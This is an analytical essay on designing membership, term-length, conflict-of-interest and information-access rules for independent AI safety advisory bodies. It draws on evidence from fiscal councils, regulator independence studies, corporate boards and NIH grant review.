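# Membership and tenure rules for independent AI safety advisory bodies

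## What independent advisory bodies do and which rules shape them

An independent advisory body is a council, panel, institute or board that judges the conduct of a more powerful government, agency or company. It can assess, warn and publish, but it makes no decisions for the organisation it oversees, which is free to ignore its advice. Sweden's Lagrådet has been such a body since 1909. Its senior judges state publicly whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes on it. As *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes, they cannot stop the bill, but their opinion appears with it, so the public can see when a government goes ahead against their advice.

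Governments, international organisations and AI companies have set up such bodies to judge the safety of AI, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of these bodies are too new to have much of a record, but fiscal councils have a longer one. Fiscal councils are public bodies, independent of the government of the day, that assess budgets and forecasts but do not set policy. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) manual *Fiscal Council Dataset*, Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted 54 of them at the end of 2024.

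Independent advisory bodies can only persuade. *International Regulatory Framework*, in which the Parliamentary Budget Office of Georgia sets out the IMF's thinking, describes the alternatives. A legislature can write a binding rule, such as a deficit ceiling, or hand the decision to an independent authority, as many countries have done with interest rates. Advisory bodies suit matters that are too complex for a rule or too political to leave to unelected experts. Much of AI safety is currently in that position. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that neither the standards nor the institutions for validating AI evaluation methods exist yet.

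An advisory body's influence therefore depends on being believed. A regulator can enforce a fine even when people distrust it, but an advisory body has no such power. Its published warnings put pressure on the organisation it oversees because voters, investors or legislators may hold them against that organisation. If the same people suspect that the body's members owe their seats or income to the organisation, its praise won't persuade them.

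Rosenbacke and colleagues think the power to advise is not enough for frontier AI. They define control as including the ability to stop an action while stopping it still matters, and at most AI laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Yet the independent body they sketch in an appendix is also advisory. It would review companies' public answers about who has the power to halt a system and publish which answers it finds credible.

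### The founding rules

Whether readers believe an adviser depends a good deal on how its founders constituted it. Their rules cover the following matters.

- Nomination and appointment: someone proposes candidates, and the appointing authority chooses. In Austria, as Alonso and colleagues record, the federal government fills six of the fiscal council's 15 seats and the chambers of business and labour fill three each, while three members for the municipalities, cities and provinces sit without a vote.
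- Eligibility: these rules settle who may serve. Ireland, Portugal and Sweden admit foreigners to their fiscal councils, which widens a small national pool, according to a note in the OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*.
- Term length and renewal: Austrian members serve six years, whereas Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* gives two years for the experts who advise the European Union on general-purpose AI. If a term is renewable, a member who wants another has a reason to please whoever grants it.
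- Staggering: staggered terms end at different dates, so that only some seats fall vacant at once. On a nine-member council with nine-year terms, one of them ending each year, a government in office for four years would normally fill four seats and never a majority.
- Removal: removal for cause means dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct or incapacity, not for disagreement. Protected tenure joins this to a fixed term and a procedure that the rules lay down in advance. In the Bahamas the governor-general can remove a member of the fiscal council on the finance minister's advice, for reasons that the law lists.
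- Pay and budget: the Austrian central bank supplies the fiscal council's staff and covers its administrative costs, so the council need not ask the finance ministry for them.
- Mandate: this is the set of tasks and questions that the founding rules give the body. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office costs policy proposals and analyses the long-term sustainability of public finances.
- Right of access: this is a legal or contractual entitlement to information that the overseen body holds. The Bahamian finance ministry has thirty days to hand over what the council requests in writing.
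- Freedom to publish: the Bahamian council must post its reports online on the day it gives them to the government or parliament, which leaves ministers no interval in which to ask for changes.

A strong rule in one area does not make up for a weak one in another. The Bahamian council has firm rights to information and publication, yet the finance minister appoints all five members, picks the chair and must approve any outside expert the council hires. Under the draft by Rosenbacke and colleagues, by contrast, members would serve three years, and only a majority of their fellow members could dismiss them. That would protect members from an angry company or minister, but it would also let a majority expel a dissenter, and no outsider could remove a bad member before their term ended.

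Ties to the overseen body need separate rules. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a member's judgement. The mildest remedy is recusal, in which the member withdraws from one matter but keeps the seat. Kalkar and colleagues support recusal for any evaluator who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. A cooling-off period is stricter and requires a set time to pass between working for the overseen body and working for its overseer, in either order. A secondment, a temporary posting of staff from one organisation to another, creates a different tie because the person expects to return. Organisations can also have conflicts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought it obvious that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it.

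### Independence from companies, governments and funders

An advisory body can be independent of one interested party yet depend heavily on another. Dependence on any of them risks capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the organization it oversees or of some other interested party.

AI safety institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models. Governments set them up, so they do not depend on companies for their existence, but they do depend on them for access to models. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), this access requires close collaboration with the leading developers, which creates a risk of capture and reduces willingness to pursue tougher enforcement. Independence from industry also does not make an institute independent of ministers. The British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, away from broad AI safety and towards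 national security, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

Governments are not neutral about AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, recommends that evaluators be independent of vendors, the police forces that use the tools, and the government departments that have staked political capital on AI's promised productivity gains.

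Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the United Nations panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. They say this is not evidence of capture, but that it leaves outsiders unable to check. They propose pooling contributions so that no one government's support corresponds to particular findings. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pool funded by frontier companies, since philanthropic money is unpredictable. That would reduce an assessor's dependence on any single company, though hardly on the industry.

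Making a panel less dependent on one party may make it more dependent on another. For example, if a law compels companies to open their files, the panel no longer needs their goodwill, but it relies on the government to enforce the law.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A body's formal independence, which is written in its rules, can differ from its actual independence, which is how independently it behaves. For example, the text of the Bahamas entry in the IMF manual describes a legal duty to publish, but the entry's summary table has "No" against publication of reports. According to the IMF working paper *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025), it is often hard to assess whether councils have in practice the independence they have in law.

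Research on European regulators has tried to measure how closely independence in practice follows the formal rules. Unlike advisers, regulators can issue orders, but similar rules on appointment, terms and dismissal govern both. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) used such rules to score formal independence. They scored actual independence using signs such as staff moves between the agency and politics, the frequency of contacts, and outside influence on the budget. Across 16 regulators, the two scores were only weakly related. The estimated slope was 0.37, with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator appeared more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's appeared less independent. Gilardi and Maggetti concluded that formal independence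 is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, came to the more hopeful conclusion that formal rules were an important determinant of agencies' actual independence. They studied agencies in seven sectors and seventeen Western European countries, and inferred actual independence from two measures of turnover among chief executives. One was the share of changes of government after which the agency's head also changed within six months. The other was one divided by the average tenure in years, so an average tenure of five years gives a score of 0.2. The rule of law also mattered, as did the number of political actors whose agreement a government needs before it can act.

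The two results are closer than they look. The margin of error for the 16 regulators is so wide that the data fit a slope twice as steep as the estimate just as well as they fit no slope. Hanretty and Koop's measure is narrow, because a secure term keeps chief executives in office whether or not ministers put pressure on them in other ways. Good rules probably help, most reliably with keeping people in their posts.

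### Why fiscal councils, and where the comparison breaks

Governments gain from optimistic forecasts, which let them cut taxes or raise spending without admitting to a larger deficit. NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011), a digest of work by the economist Jeffrey Frankel, reports that official forecasts of the budget balance in 33 countries were too favourable by an average of 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent at two years and 1.5 percent at three. Forecasts were even more biased in countries under a formal budget rule, particularly those in the euro area. Governments that broke the limits evidently adjusted the forecast instead of the policy. Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications* (2011) says Chile's official forecasts stayed realistic even in booms because independent expert panels estimate the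 long-run trends behind the budget.

A frontier AI developer has a similar motive, because a confident safety claim allows an earlier release and reassures customers. If a law ties release to a safety threshold, the euro area's experience gives some reason to expect that developers' own estimates will tend to fall on the side that permits release.

Governments and developers also know more than their critics. *Fiscal forecast errors* models an independent agency that tries to stay close to the government's forecast because the government has private information. Such an agency can adopt the government's bias along with its knowledge. In AI, developers hold the data, logs and models, and Kalkar and colleagues find that they largely dictate what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what becomes public. A panel that does no testing of its own inherits this problem. The UN panel's first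 report warns that developers conduct many safety assessments themselves, but Tucker and colleagues observe that the report's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on developers' evidence.

The comparison weakens because outsiders can check budget forecasts more easily than AI safety claims. Budgets are largely public, and the accounts show the actual deficit within a few years, which is how Frankel could measure the optimism in official forecasts. Companies keep the internals of frontier models secret, and a year without a disaster does not prove that a safety claim was right.

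Staffing is a further difficulty. Fiscal councils can draw on economists who understand budgets from universities and central banks as well as finance ministries. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and, according to Kalkar and colleagues, overlaps heavily with the staff of the frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. Members of both groups often share friends and assumptions about which risks matter, and rules about shareholdings don't cover such ties. A strict bar on past employment that does little harm to a fiscal council could leave an AI panel short of people who understand the models.

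AI safety advisory bodies also work on shorter timescales than fiscal councils. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) found that new fiscal councils improved governments' growth forecasts within two years, but their revenue and spending forecasts only after four or five. Frontier AI changes within months. A finding about one version of a model needs fresh review when the next version arrives, and a member's expertise goes out of date almost as fast.

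Finally, a parliament that creates a fiscal council can order its own finance ministry to give the council access to its accounts. In AI, the organisation being overseen may be a private company, perhaps in another country, and outside evaluation has mostly happened when the company invited or paid for it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Legislation has begun to cover these companies, but unevenly. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a Californian law that sets up a scheme to approve verifiers but does not require developers to use them.

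For these reasons, keeping members at a distance from the body they oversee has greater drawbacks here than it does for a fiscal council. Barring everyone with ties to the developers excludes people likely to favor them, but also many of the people who know how the systems work. Short terms keep members from growing too comfortable, but members may have to leave just as they have learned the job. Anyone designing such a body has to judge when these rules reduce competence and continuity more than they improve impartiality.

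## How term lengths and conflict rules trade control against knowledge

Economists have studied the trade-off between distance and knowledge in company boards, research funding and the civil service. Directors can overrule a chief executive and grant reviewers help decide who gets money, while members of AI advisory panels only give opinions. But all of them judge people who know more than they do, and researchers have measured some effects of changing membership rules.

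### Why managers tell strict boards less

A company's board both monitors and advises the chief executive. Directors need information for both jobs, and much of it comes from the chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models the dilemma this creates. A chief executive who is open with the board gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere.

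In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be, on a scale I from 0 to 1. The manager then learns facts about the projects open to the company and decides whether to share them with the board. Next, the board investigates and tries to take control of the decision. If it succeeds, it picks the project it thinks best for shareholders. If it fails, the manager picks after hearing the board's advice. The manager's favourite project differs a little from the shareholders', and the manager also gets a benefit, b, from being in charge.

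Independent directors find it less costly to confront the manager, so they try harder to take control. Directors also try harder when they know the facts, because they can then choose the right project and not merely a less biased one. Sharing the facts therefore raises the manager's chance of losing control, by I × v, where v is the uncertainty left after good advice. If the manager keeps quiet, the board has no useful advice to give and the uncertainty stays at a higher level, V. The manager shares the facts only if

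V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v)

The left side is the gain from better advice. The right side is the added chance that the manager loses control, multiplied by the manager's net loss if that happens. This net loss is a little less than b because an informed board chooses well. The right side grows with the board's independence, I, so the manager stops sharing information once I passes a threshold. That threshold is lower for managers who value control more.

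The best board for shareholders depends on how much the manager minds losing control. If the manager minds little, shareholders can appoint a fully independent board and the manager will still tell it everything. If the manager minds more, they may do best with a board just friendly enough to keep the manager talking. If the manager minds a great deal, a board that friendly would not be worth having, and shareholders may prefer a fully independent one even though the manager will tell it nothing. This only makes sense if directors sometimes discover the facts by themselves. When directors depend almost entirely on the manager for information, shareholders always choose a board the manager will talk to.

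Adams and Ferreira make four basic assumptions:

- Managers dislike monitoring because they value control.
- Managers like advice, which raises the firm's value and leaves the choice to them.
- Boards do both jobs better when they know more.
- Boards depend on the manager for facts about the firm.

A legal right of access only partly removes the dependence on the manager. Adams and Ferreira doubt that directors could get the facts by punishing a manager who withholds them, because directors spend little time in the firm and may not know what information they need. A statutory right is limited by the same problem. The Bahamian finance ministry has to answer its fiscal council's written requests, but the council must first know what to request. An AI panel with a right to see safety tests could demand the results of every test it had heard of, but it would still rely on the developer's engineers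 to mention a test they had abandoned or to explain why a score had jumped.

Access to information weakens the case for a friendly board. Adams and Ferreira expected American rules that make executives certify their accounts to weaken that case, but not to remove it. They also warned that making boards more independent does little to improve governance unless the boards get better information.

I think the assumption that managers want advice is at least as doubtful for AI panels. A developer may believe that outsiders can't teach it anything about its own models. V and v are then almost equal, and the developer has no reason to volunteer information to a panel that could embarrass it, even a fairly friendly one. The panel would gain very little by giving up independence, and would have to compel the developer to disclose information.

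Shareholders can also split advising and monitoring between two boards, as in several European countries, where one board manages and another supervises. In the model's version of this system, the manager confides in the management board, which doesn't pass on what it hears to the supervisors. The supervisors can be fully independent because nobody expects the manager to confide in them. But they also know less, so shareholders do better with two boards only when the manager strongly dislikes losing control. An AI developer could likewise consult a confidential group of advisers while a separate public panel, with its own right to documents, assessed the results. The panel wouldn't hear what the developer told its advisers, so the arrangement makes most sense where the developer wouldn't have told the panel anyway.

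### Outside directors where information is costly

Researchers can't easily observe what managers keep from their boards, but they can see how companies perform after adding outsiders. A plain comparison would mislead, because companies often change their boards in response to trouble. New American law and stock exchange rules offered a way around this problem between 1999 and 2003, by requiring listed companies to have fully independent audit committees and then boards with independent majorities. Some companies already complied, while others had to find new directors whether or not they were in trouble.

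*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference to estimate the effect of the added outsiders. The study compared companies' performance in 2000 and 2005, and sorted the companies by how hard they were for an outsider to understand. Its index of this difficulty combined the number of financial analysts who followed a company, how much their profit forecasts disagreed and how far the forecasts missed.

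On average, a larger share of independent directors made no clear difference to company performance. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports that the effect depended on how hard a company was for outsiders to understand. In the easiest quarter of companies, a 10 percent increase in the share of independent directors went with a 1.3 percent higher return on assets and an 8.1 percent higher Tobin's Q (a firm's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets). In the hardest quarter, the same increase went with a 1.7 percent lower return on assets and a 15.8 percent lower Q. Annual stock returns were 3.8 percent higher in the easiest group and 2.4 percent lower in the hardest.

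These results fit the idea that an outsider who can't get good information does harm, rather than just failing to help. Duchin and colleagues also accounted for directors' financial expertise, academic posts and executive experience elsewhere, and found that none of these had a significant effect on performance. Tung takes this to mean that monitoring matters more than advice. It may also mean that general expertise is a poor substitute for knowing the firm.

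The size of the effects is uncertain. Tung points out that directors see far more than analysts do, so a board may understand a company that analysts find confusing. Companies also influence how well analysts understand them, for example by giving more or less guidance on expected profits.

A more hopeful possibility is that independent directors make a company easier to understand. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012), in *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, studied 1,892 firms and the same wave of exchange rules. At firms that had to add independent directors, managers issued more frequent and precise forecasts, and share trading showed less sign that some investors knew much more than others. But where managers were well entrenched, forecasts became rarer and vaguer after the board grew more independent, much as the friendly-board model would predict.

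The two sets of findings are compatible. Many companies probably opened up when outsiders arrived, but some of the most opaque did not open up enough. Frontier developers are surely among the hardest organisations for outsiders to understand. A new AI panel could still hope to obtain information that developers do not publish today, but it would be unwise to count on this from a developer whose leaders feel secure enough to refuse.

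Strict monitoring may also weaken a board's advice in a way that better information does not fix. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) studied boards on which most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards controlled executive pay more tightly and were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, but they gave weaker strategic advice.

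### Reviewers who know the field and favour it

Conflict rules assume that people with ties to a subject judge it less fairly. Such people may also judge it better, and a study of American medical research has measured both effects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its research money on the advice of committees of working scientists. Reviewers often specialise in the same narrow area as an applicant, so they understand the proposal but also have reasons to want that area to prosper.

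Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, matched almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured an application's quality by the publications and citations that resulted from the work. She could do this even for many rejected applications, because applicants had often nearly finished the research before applying and published it anyway.

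Good applicants get cited more, so simply counting the reviewers who had cited an applicant would confuse favouritism with merit. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four years, and temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

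Each additional related permanent member on an NIH review committee raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Reviewers therefore favoured their own areas, but they also judged quality more accurately there. The link between scores and outcomes was more than 50 percent stronger for applicants with at least one related permanent member. If the committees had treated these applicants as if they had no such ties, the quality of NIH-funded research would have fallen by two to three percent.

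That is a small net gain, and the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. Citations are also an imperfect test, because they come largely from the same field. If the whole field overrates a certain kind of work, that work will be cited too much. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a clubby field may discourage newcomers from applying. A comparison of funded and rejected projects would miss this effect, because it includes only people who applied.

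Li's theoretical model also implies a limit on how much bias a committee should tolerate. In the model, a reviewer knows more about related applications but gets a private benefit when the committee funds one. The committee should follow the reviewer's recommendations while that benefit is small. Above a certain size, the reviewer would recommend so many weak projects that the committee can learn nothing from the recommendations, however much the reviewer knows, and it funds none of the recommended projects.

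Conflict rules should therefore distinguish ties that bring knowledge from ties that don't. A ban on past employment may deprive a panel of a great deal of expertise, because someone who has spent five years testing models at a frontier developer has learned things the panel needs. A ban on shareholdings excludes little expertise, apart from that of candidates who would refuse to sell, because people learn nothing by owning shares. The reviewers in Li's study had intellectual ties to applicants, not financial ones. Studies of drug advisory committees address financial ties more directly.

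Recusal only partly removes the bias of an expert with a conflict of interest. The expert shares their knowledge with the panel and leaves before the vote, but a slanted explanation can still sway the members who vote. Li observes that it is hard to get all of experts' information without also getting the influence of their interests.

A list of forbidden ties also cannot catch everything that makes people lenient. Tung describes research by Hwang and Kim on large American companies between 1996 and 2005, which looked at directors who were independent under the usual rules but shared a background with the chief executive, such as military service, a home region or an academic discipline. Having one such director on an audit committee that counted as fully independent was associated with a chief executive bonus about $734,000 higher, when the average bonus was $2.6 million. Hwang and Kim did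 not allow for some other known social influences on pay. Tung doubts that any workable rule could cover shared backgrounds, since they apply to huge numbers of people. Such ties are common in the small pool of AI evaluators.

### When several outsiders beat one insider

A panel has more than one member, and that affects how much bias or ignorance it can afford. The following calculation is illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose that each member of a panel estimates the size of some risk, and the panel reports the average. If members make their individual errors separately, then for a panel of n members

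expected squared error = shared bias squared + noise variance / n

Averaging members' judgements reduces random errors but not a bias they all share. Suppose insiders know the systems well but all lean towards the developer, so their judgements have a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Outsiders lean neither way but know much less, so their judgements have no bias and a variance of 9.

One insider then has an expected squared error of 5 and one outsider has 9, so a body with a single seat should choose the insider. With two members, the expected error is 4.5 for either group. With three, it is 3 for outsiders and 4.33 for insiders, and the gap widens with every further member.

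Now suppose that the outsiders all read the same company report. If the report is wrong, they are all wrong in the same direction. Let this shared error account for half of their variance, or 4.5. Averaging reduces only the other half, so the outsiders' expected squared error is now 4.5 + 4.5/n, which is higher than the insiders' 4 + 1/n at every panel size.

| Panel | Outsiders make separate errors | Outsiders share half their variance |
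|---|---|---|
| One insider | 5 | 5 |
| One outsider | 9 | 9 |
| Two insiders | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two outsiders | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Three insiders | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Three outsiders | 3 | 6 |
| Two insiders and one outsider | 3 | 3 |
| One insider and two outsiders | 2.56 | 3.56 |

With these numbers, adding outsiders does not help if they all depend on the developer for their facts. If better access cut the shared error from half of the outsiders' variance to a third, six outsiders would be more accurate than six insiders. A panel gains more from each added outsider when it can run its own tests, or when its members draw on different sources, than when it receives a briefing.

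The mixed panels do well in both columns. Insiders add precision and outsiders dilute the bias, so a three-member panel with either mixture has an error smaller than or equal to that of a panel of one kind. This depends on the outsiders judging independently. If they defer to the insider's greater knowledge, they also take on the insider's bias, as the fiscal agency that stays close to the government's forecast does.

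The sums give equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of danger, but missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. This counts against insiders who lean towards reassurance. The sums also leave out a point in insiders' favour, which is that readers can correct for a known bias but not for random error. Publishing members' past jobs and shareholdings helps readers correct for bias, although they still have to guess its size.

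### Why secure tenure rewards learning the job

A new panel member with an excellent grasp of machine learning may still have to learn how a particular developer puts together its test reports and what its staff tend to leave out. This knowledge is of little use elsewhere, so a member who spends a year acquiring it and then loses the seat has wasted much of the effort. Members who expect to be replaced may not bother to learn it.

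*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this problem in the civil service over two periods. Officials are either zealots, who care about policy, or slackers, who care only about pay, and the legislature can't tell them apart. In the first period, each official decides whether to put in the effort to learn the job, and then whether to stay on, although an outside job would pay more in the second period. The legislature sees who has become an expert and decides how much freedom to give them over policy.

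Tenure affects whether a zealot has reason to learn the job. Suppose the burden of learning it is equivalent to 3 units, and the knowledge is worth 2 units to them in each year they can use it. In a one-year post, learning would leave them worse off by 1, so they don't learn. If they are certain to keep the post for two years, learning leaves them better off by 1. If they have only an even chance of keeping it for the second year, the expected benefit is 3 and they break even, before counting the higher pay they could have had elsewhere.

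In the model, officials need some freedom to act on what they have learned as well as secure tenure, because without that freedom the knowledge is worth nothing to them. Higher pay can't replace this freedom, because if the government outbid outside employers, slackers would stay too, and they would still have no reason to learn.

This expertise comes with politicisation, because the officials who learn the job and stay are the ones who care about the outcome, and they use their freedom to push policy towards their own preferences. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a civil service of neutral experts is not a stable result unless officials happen to want what the legislature wants.

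Advisers don't make policy, so the closest thing they have to discretion over policy is probably the right to choose what they investigate and to publish what they find. If so, even a long term would give members little reason to master the job when the ministry sets the panel's agenda and can delay its reports. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) reaches a related result for American officials. In its model, when a president imposes policy from above, the officials who care most about policy make less effort, and some resign.

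Long terms on an AI panel appeal most to people with strong views about AI, since most candidates could earn more in industry. Some will think the dangers are grave, and others will think they are exaggerated. An appointing authority can respond by appointing people who disagree with each other. Looking for members with no opinions wouldn't solve the problem, because they may not do the work.

Short renewable terms give members a reason to please ministers. They also weaken the incentive to learn, because a member can't count on a second term. A single six-year term with protected tenure makes learning more worthwhile.

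### Terms, seats and experience

Longer terms also limit how many members one government can choose, especially if the terms end at different times. If a panel has nine members who all serve two-year terms that end together, an appointing authority that holds office for four years fills every seat twice. If members serve six years and three seats fall vacant every two years, it fills six seats and gains a majority of its own appointees in the second round, which comes in its third or fourth year. Nine-year terms with one vacancy a year, as in the earlier example, limit it to four appointments.

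These figures assume that members serve out their terms. One early resignation on the nine-year panel lets the authority fill a fifth seat, which gives it a majority, unless the replacement serves only the rest of the old term and someone else chooses them. A second period in office has a larger effect, because after eight years the same authority would have filled eight of the nine seats and held a majority since the fifth year.

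One has to weigh this gain in control against changes in two kinds of knowledge. Members learn more about the job as they serve, but their technical knowledge goes out of date, quickly in the case of frontier AI, unless they have some way to keep up. The table below adds a rough measure of each. The last column is illustrative and assumes that members arrive fully up to date, that their technical knowledge then loses half its value every two years, and that they do nothing to refresh it.

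| Terms on a panel of nine | Seats filled in four years | Average time served by sitting members | Average technical knowledge still current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, all ending together | 9 | 1 year | 72 percent |
| Six years, three seats vacant every two years | 6 | 3 years | 42 percent |
| Nine years, one seat vacant each year | 4 | 4.5 years | 31 percent |

Average service on the two-year panel is one year over time, but it ranges from zero just after a changeover to two years just before the next. A member who needs a year to learn the job spends half the term doing so. On the nine-year panel, average service only moves between four and five years. A developer that wanted to present old test results as new would find the two-year panel easier to fool.

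The figures for technical knowledge depend heavily on the assumed rate of decay. If knowledge lost half its value every six years, which may be more realistic for budget economics, members with nine-year terms would keep 62 percent of it on average. A fiscal council can therefore adopt the long terms of a central bank or a court with only a modest loss of knowledge. An AI panel with such long terms might end up with members who had a rather poor understanding of the developers' latest models, even though they knew the developers' habits very well.

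An average may also be the wrong measure, because a panel needs only a few members who are up to date, and colleagues who listen to them. The nine-year panel always has one member who arrived within the past year and three who arrived within the past three years. The six-year panel has three who arrived within the past two years. Staggering terms therefore brings in current knowledge steadily, as well as limiting what one government can do.

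If technical knowledge loses half its value in two years, a two-year cooling-off period between leaving a developer and joining the panel halves the value of a candidate's knowledge before their first meeting. A rule that stops members from joining a developer for two years after they leave the panel avoids this loss, although it will deter candidates who expect to return to industry. Where expertise ages fast, restrictions on later employment seem better than waiting periods before joining. They also address the concern that a member will go easy on a future employer, which waiting periods don't.

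Members who regularly test new models will keep up better than members who read about them. But testing requires access, and members who work closely with a developer for years may come to sympathize with it, a familiar worry about examiners posted inside banks. The NIH committees suggest another solution. They typically combine 15 to 30 permanent members on four-year terms with 10 to 20 temporary reviewers. An AI panel could similarly give its voting members long, staggered terms and give short appointments to specialists who have just come from working on current models. The voting members should choose those specialists, because a minister who chose them could regain some of the influence that long terms take away.

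## Fiscal councils across countries: standards, common rules and measured effects

Dozens of governments have chosen terms of office, conflict-of-interest rules and access rights for a fiscal council. In February 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, gave them a common standard by adopting 22 principles for such bodies. The principles are recommendations, and countries have followed some far more closely than others.

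### What the OECD recommends

The OECD recommends choosing fiscal council leaders on merit and technical competence, without reference to political affiliation. The founding law should state the qualifications, including proven competence in economics and public finance and familiarity with the budget process. It should also state the length of a term, the number of terms a leader may serve, and the grounds and process for dismissal. Terms should be independent of the electoral cycle, and the OECD suggests making them longer than that cycle.

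Even when members' terms outlast a parliament, one government can fill most of a council's seats. With evenly staggered terms of T years, a government in office for g years fills about g/T of the seats. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues, 2024) describes Chile's council, which has five members on five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A president in office for four years would nominate four of the five, so the main check is that the Senate must approve them. To keep a four-year government to fewer than half the seats, terms have to exceed eight years. Council terms typically run from four to nine years, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, so only those near the top of the range are long enough.

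The OECD recommends that the head of a council be paid and preferably work full time. It accepts a part-time head where the council's work is narrow or another institution does some of it. Sweden's council, for example, can use the forecasts of a separate economic research institute. The OECD also recommends strict conflict-of-interest rules for part-time members, applied equally to their other jobs in the public and private sectors. An AI panel that followed this advice would treat a member's second job in a ministry as seriously as one at an AI developer.

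The OECD notes that a government knows more than its fiscal council, however well funded the council is. It therefore recommends that the law guarantee full and timely access to all relevant information, including the methods and assumptions behind the budget, normally at no cost, and that the law also set out any restrictions. Security clearance for the council's staff is one safeguard for sensitive material. For an AI panel, equivalent access would cover how a developer ran a safety test and which results it left out, as well as the final score.

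A council's budget should match its tasks. Governments should publish the budget and treat it like those of other independent bodies, such as audit offices. Multi-year funding commitments give further protection. The council's leaders should be free to hire and dismiss staff and to set their own work programme. Outside experts, such as another country's council, should evaluate the work from time to time.

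In September 2025 the OECD commented on a bill to establish Northern Ireland's existing fiscal council in law. *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill* rates the bill as well aligned with ten of these principles, partly aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven. The bill was strong on the council's functions, its right to information and its duty to publish. But the Department of Finance would appoint the members without stated merit criteria, approve the terms on which the council employed staff, and include the council's costs in the department's own spending estimates.

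The OECD recommended written qualifications, staggered terms and a separate budget line. It noted that many countries require a second authority, such as a parliamentary budget committee, to approve appointments. It also advised appointing new members before the old ones leave. This matters because a government can weaken a council by leaving seats empty.

### What the law says about 54 councils

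The IMF's September 2025 dataset covers the 54 councils operating at the end of 2024 and records the legal position of each, mostly as yes-or-no answers. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, the working paper based on it, reports that councils typically have legal autonomy, multi-year budget safeguards, free and timely access to information, transparent appointment procedures and some freedom to recruit. They usually have around six members. Most allow reappointment, and about half can recruit foreigners.

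Fiscal councils have three main appointment routes, through the government, parliament, or another institution such as the head of state, and some countries combine them. The finance minister appoints the whole council in the Bahamas, while Chile's president needs the Senate's agreement to appoint members. In Aruba, which is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Kingdom's council of ministers chooses the members, so Aruba's government doesn't choose who supervises it.

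Budget protection looks much rarer in the OECD's figures than in the IMF's. Using the OECD's 2021 database, which covers about 40 institutions in OECD countries and Brazil, Caldera Sánchez and colleagues report that only 14 percent had multi-year funding guaranteed by law, 54 percent had a guaranteed separate budget line, and 41 percent had full independence in using their budget to recruit staff. The two sources differ in both their samples and their definitions. The IMF counts a budget as safeguarded if it has its own line, comes from the central bank, forms part of parliament's budget, or has any other guarantee commonly given to independent institutions. A separate line lets outsiders see a cut, but a multi-year guarantee makes it harder to impose one.

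Fiscal councils with the same yes-or-no codes can differ in how well they are protected. In the first four entries of the IMF manual, Alonso and colleagues record that the councils of Aruba, Australia, Austria and the Bahamas all have legal independence, budget safeguards and the right to select staff. Yet the Bahamian council gets its secretariat from the finance ministry and submits its budget to the minister, while the Austrian council relies on the central bank for its staff.

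Such data can still show which legal provisions are common and whether councils that have them perform better, but not whether a ministry answers requests on time or whether members censor themselves. Alonso and colleagues say that they record the rules, not how far anyone follows them. The IMF data also cover only a single point in time. The *Comparative IFI Dataset* tracks the laws governing 44 institutions in 39 countries until the end of 2018, so researchers can see what happened before and after a legal change, but it too covers only the law.

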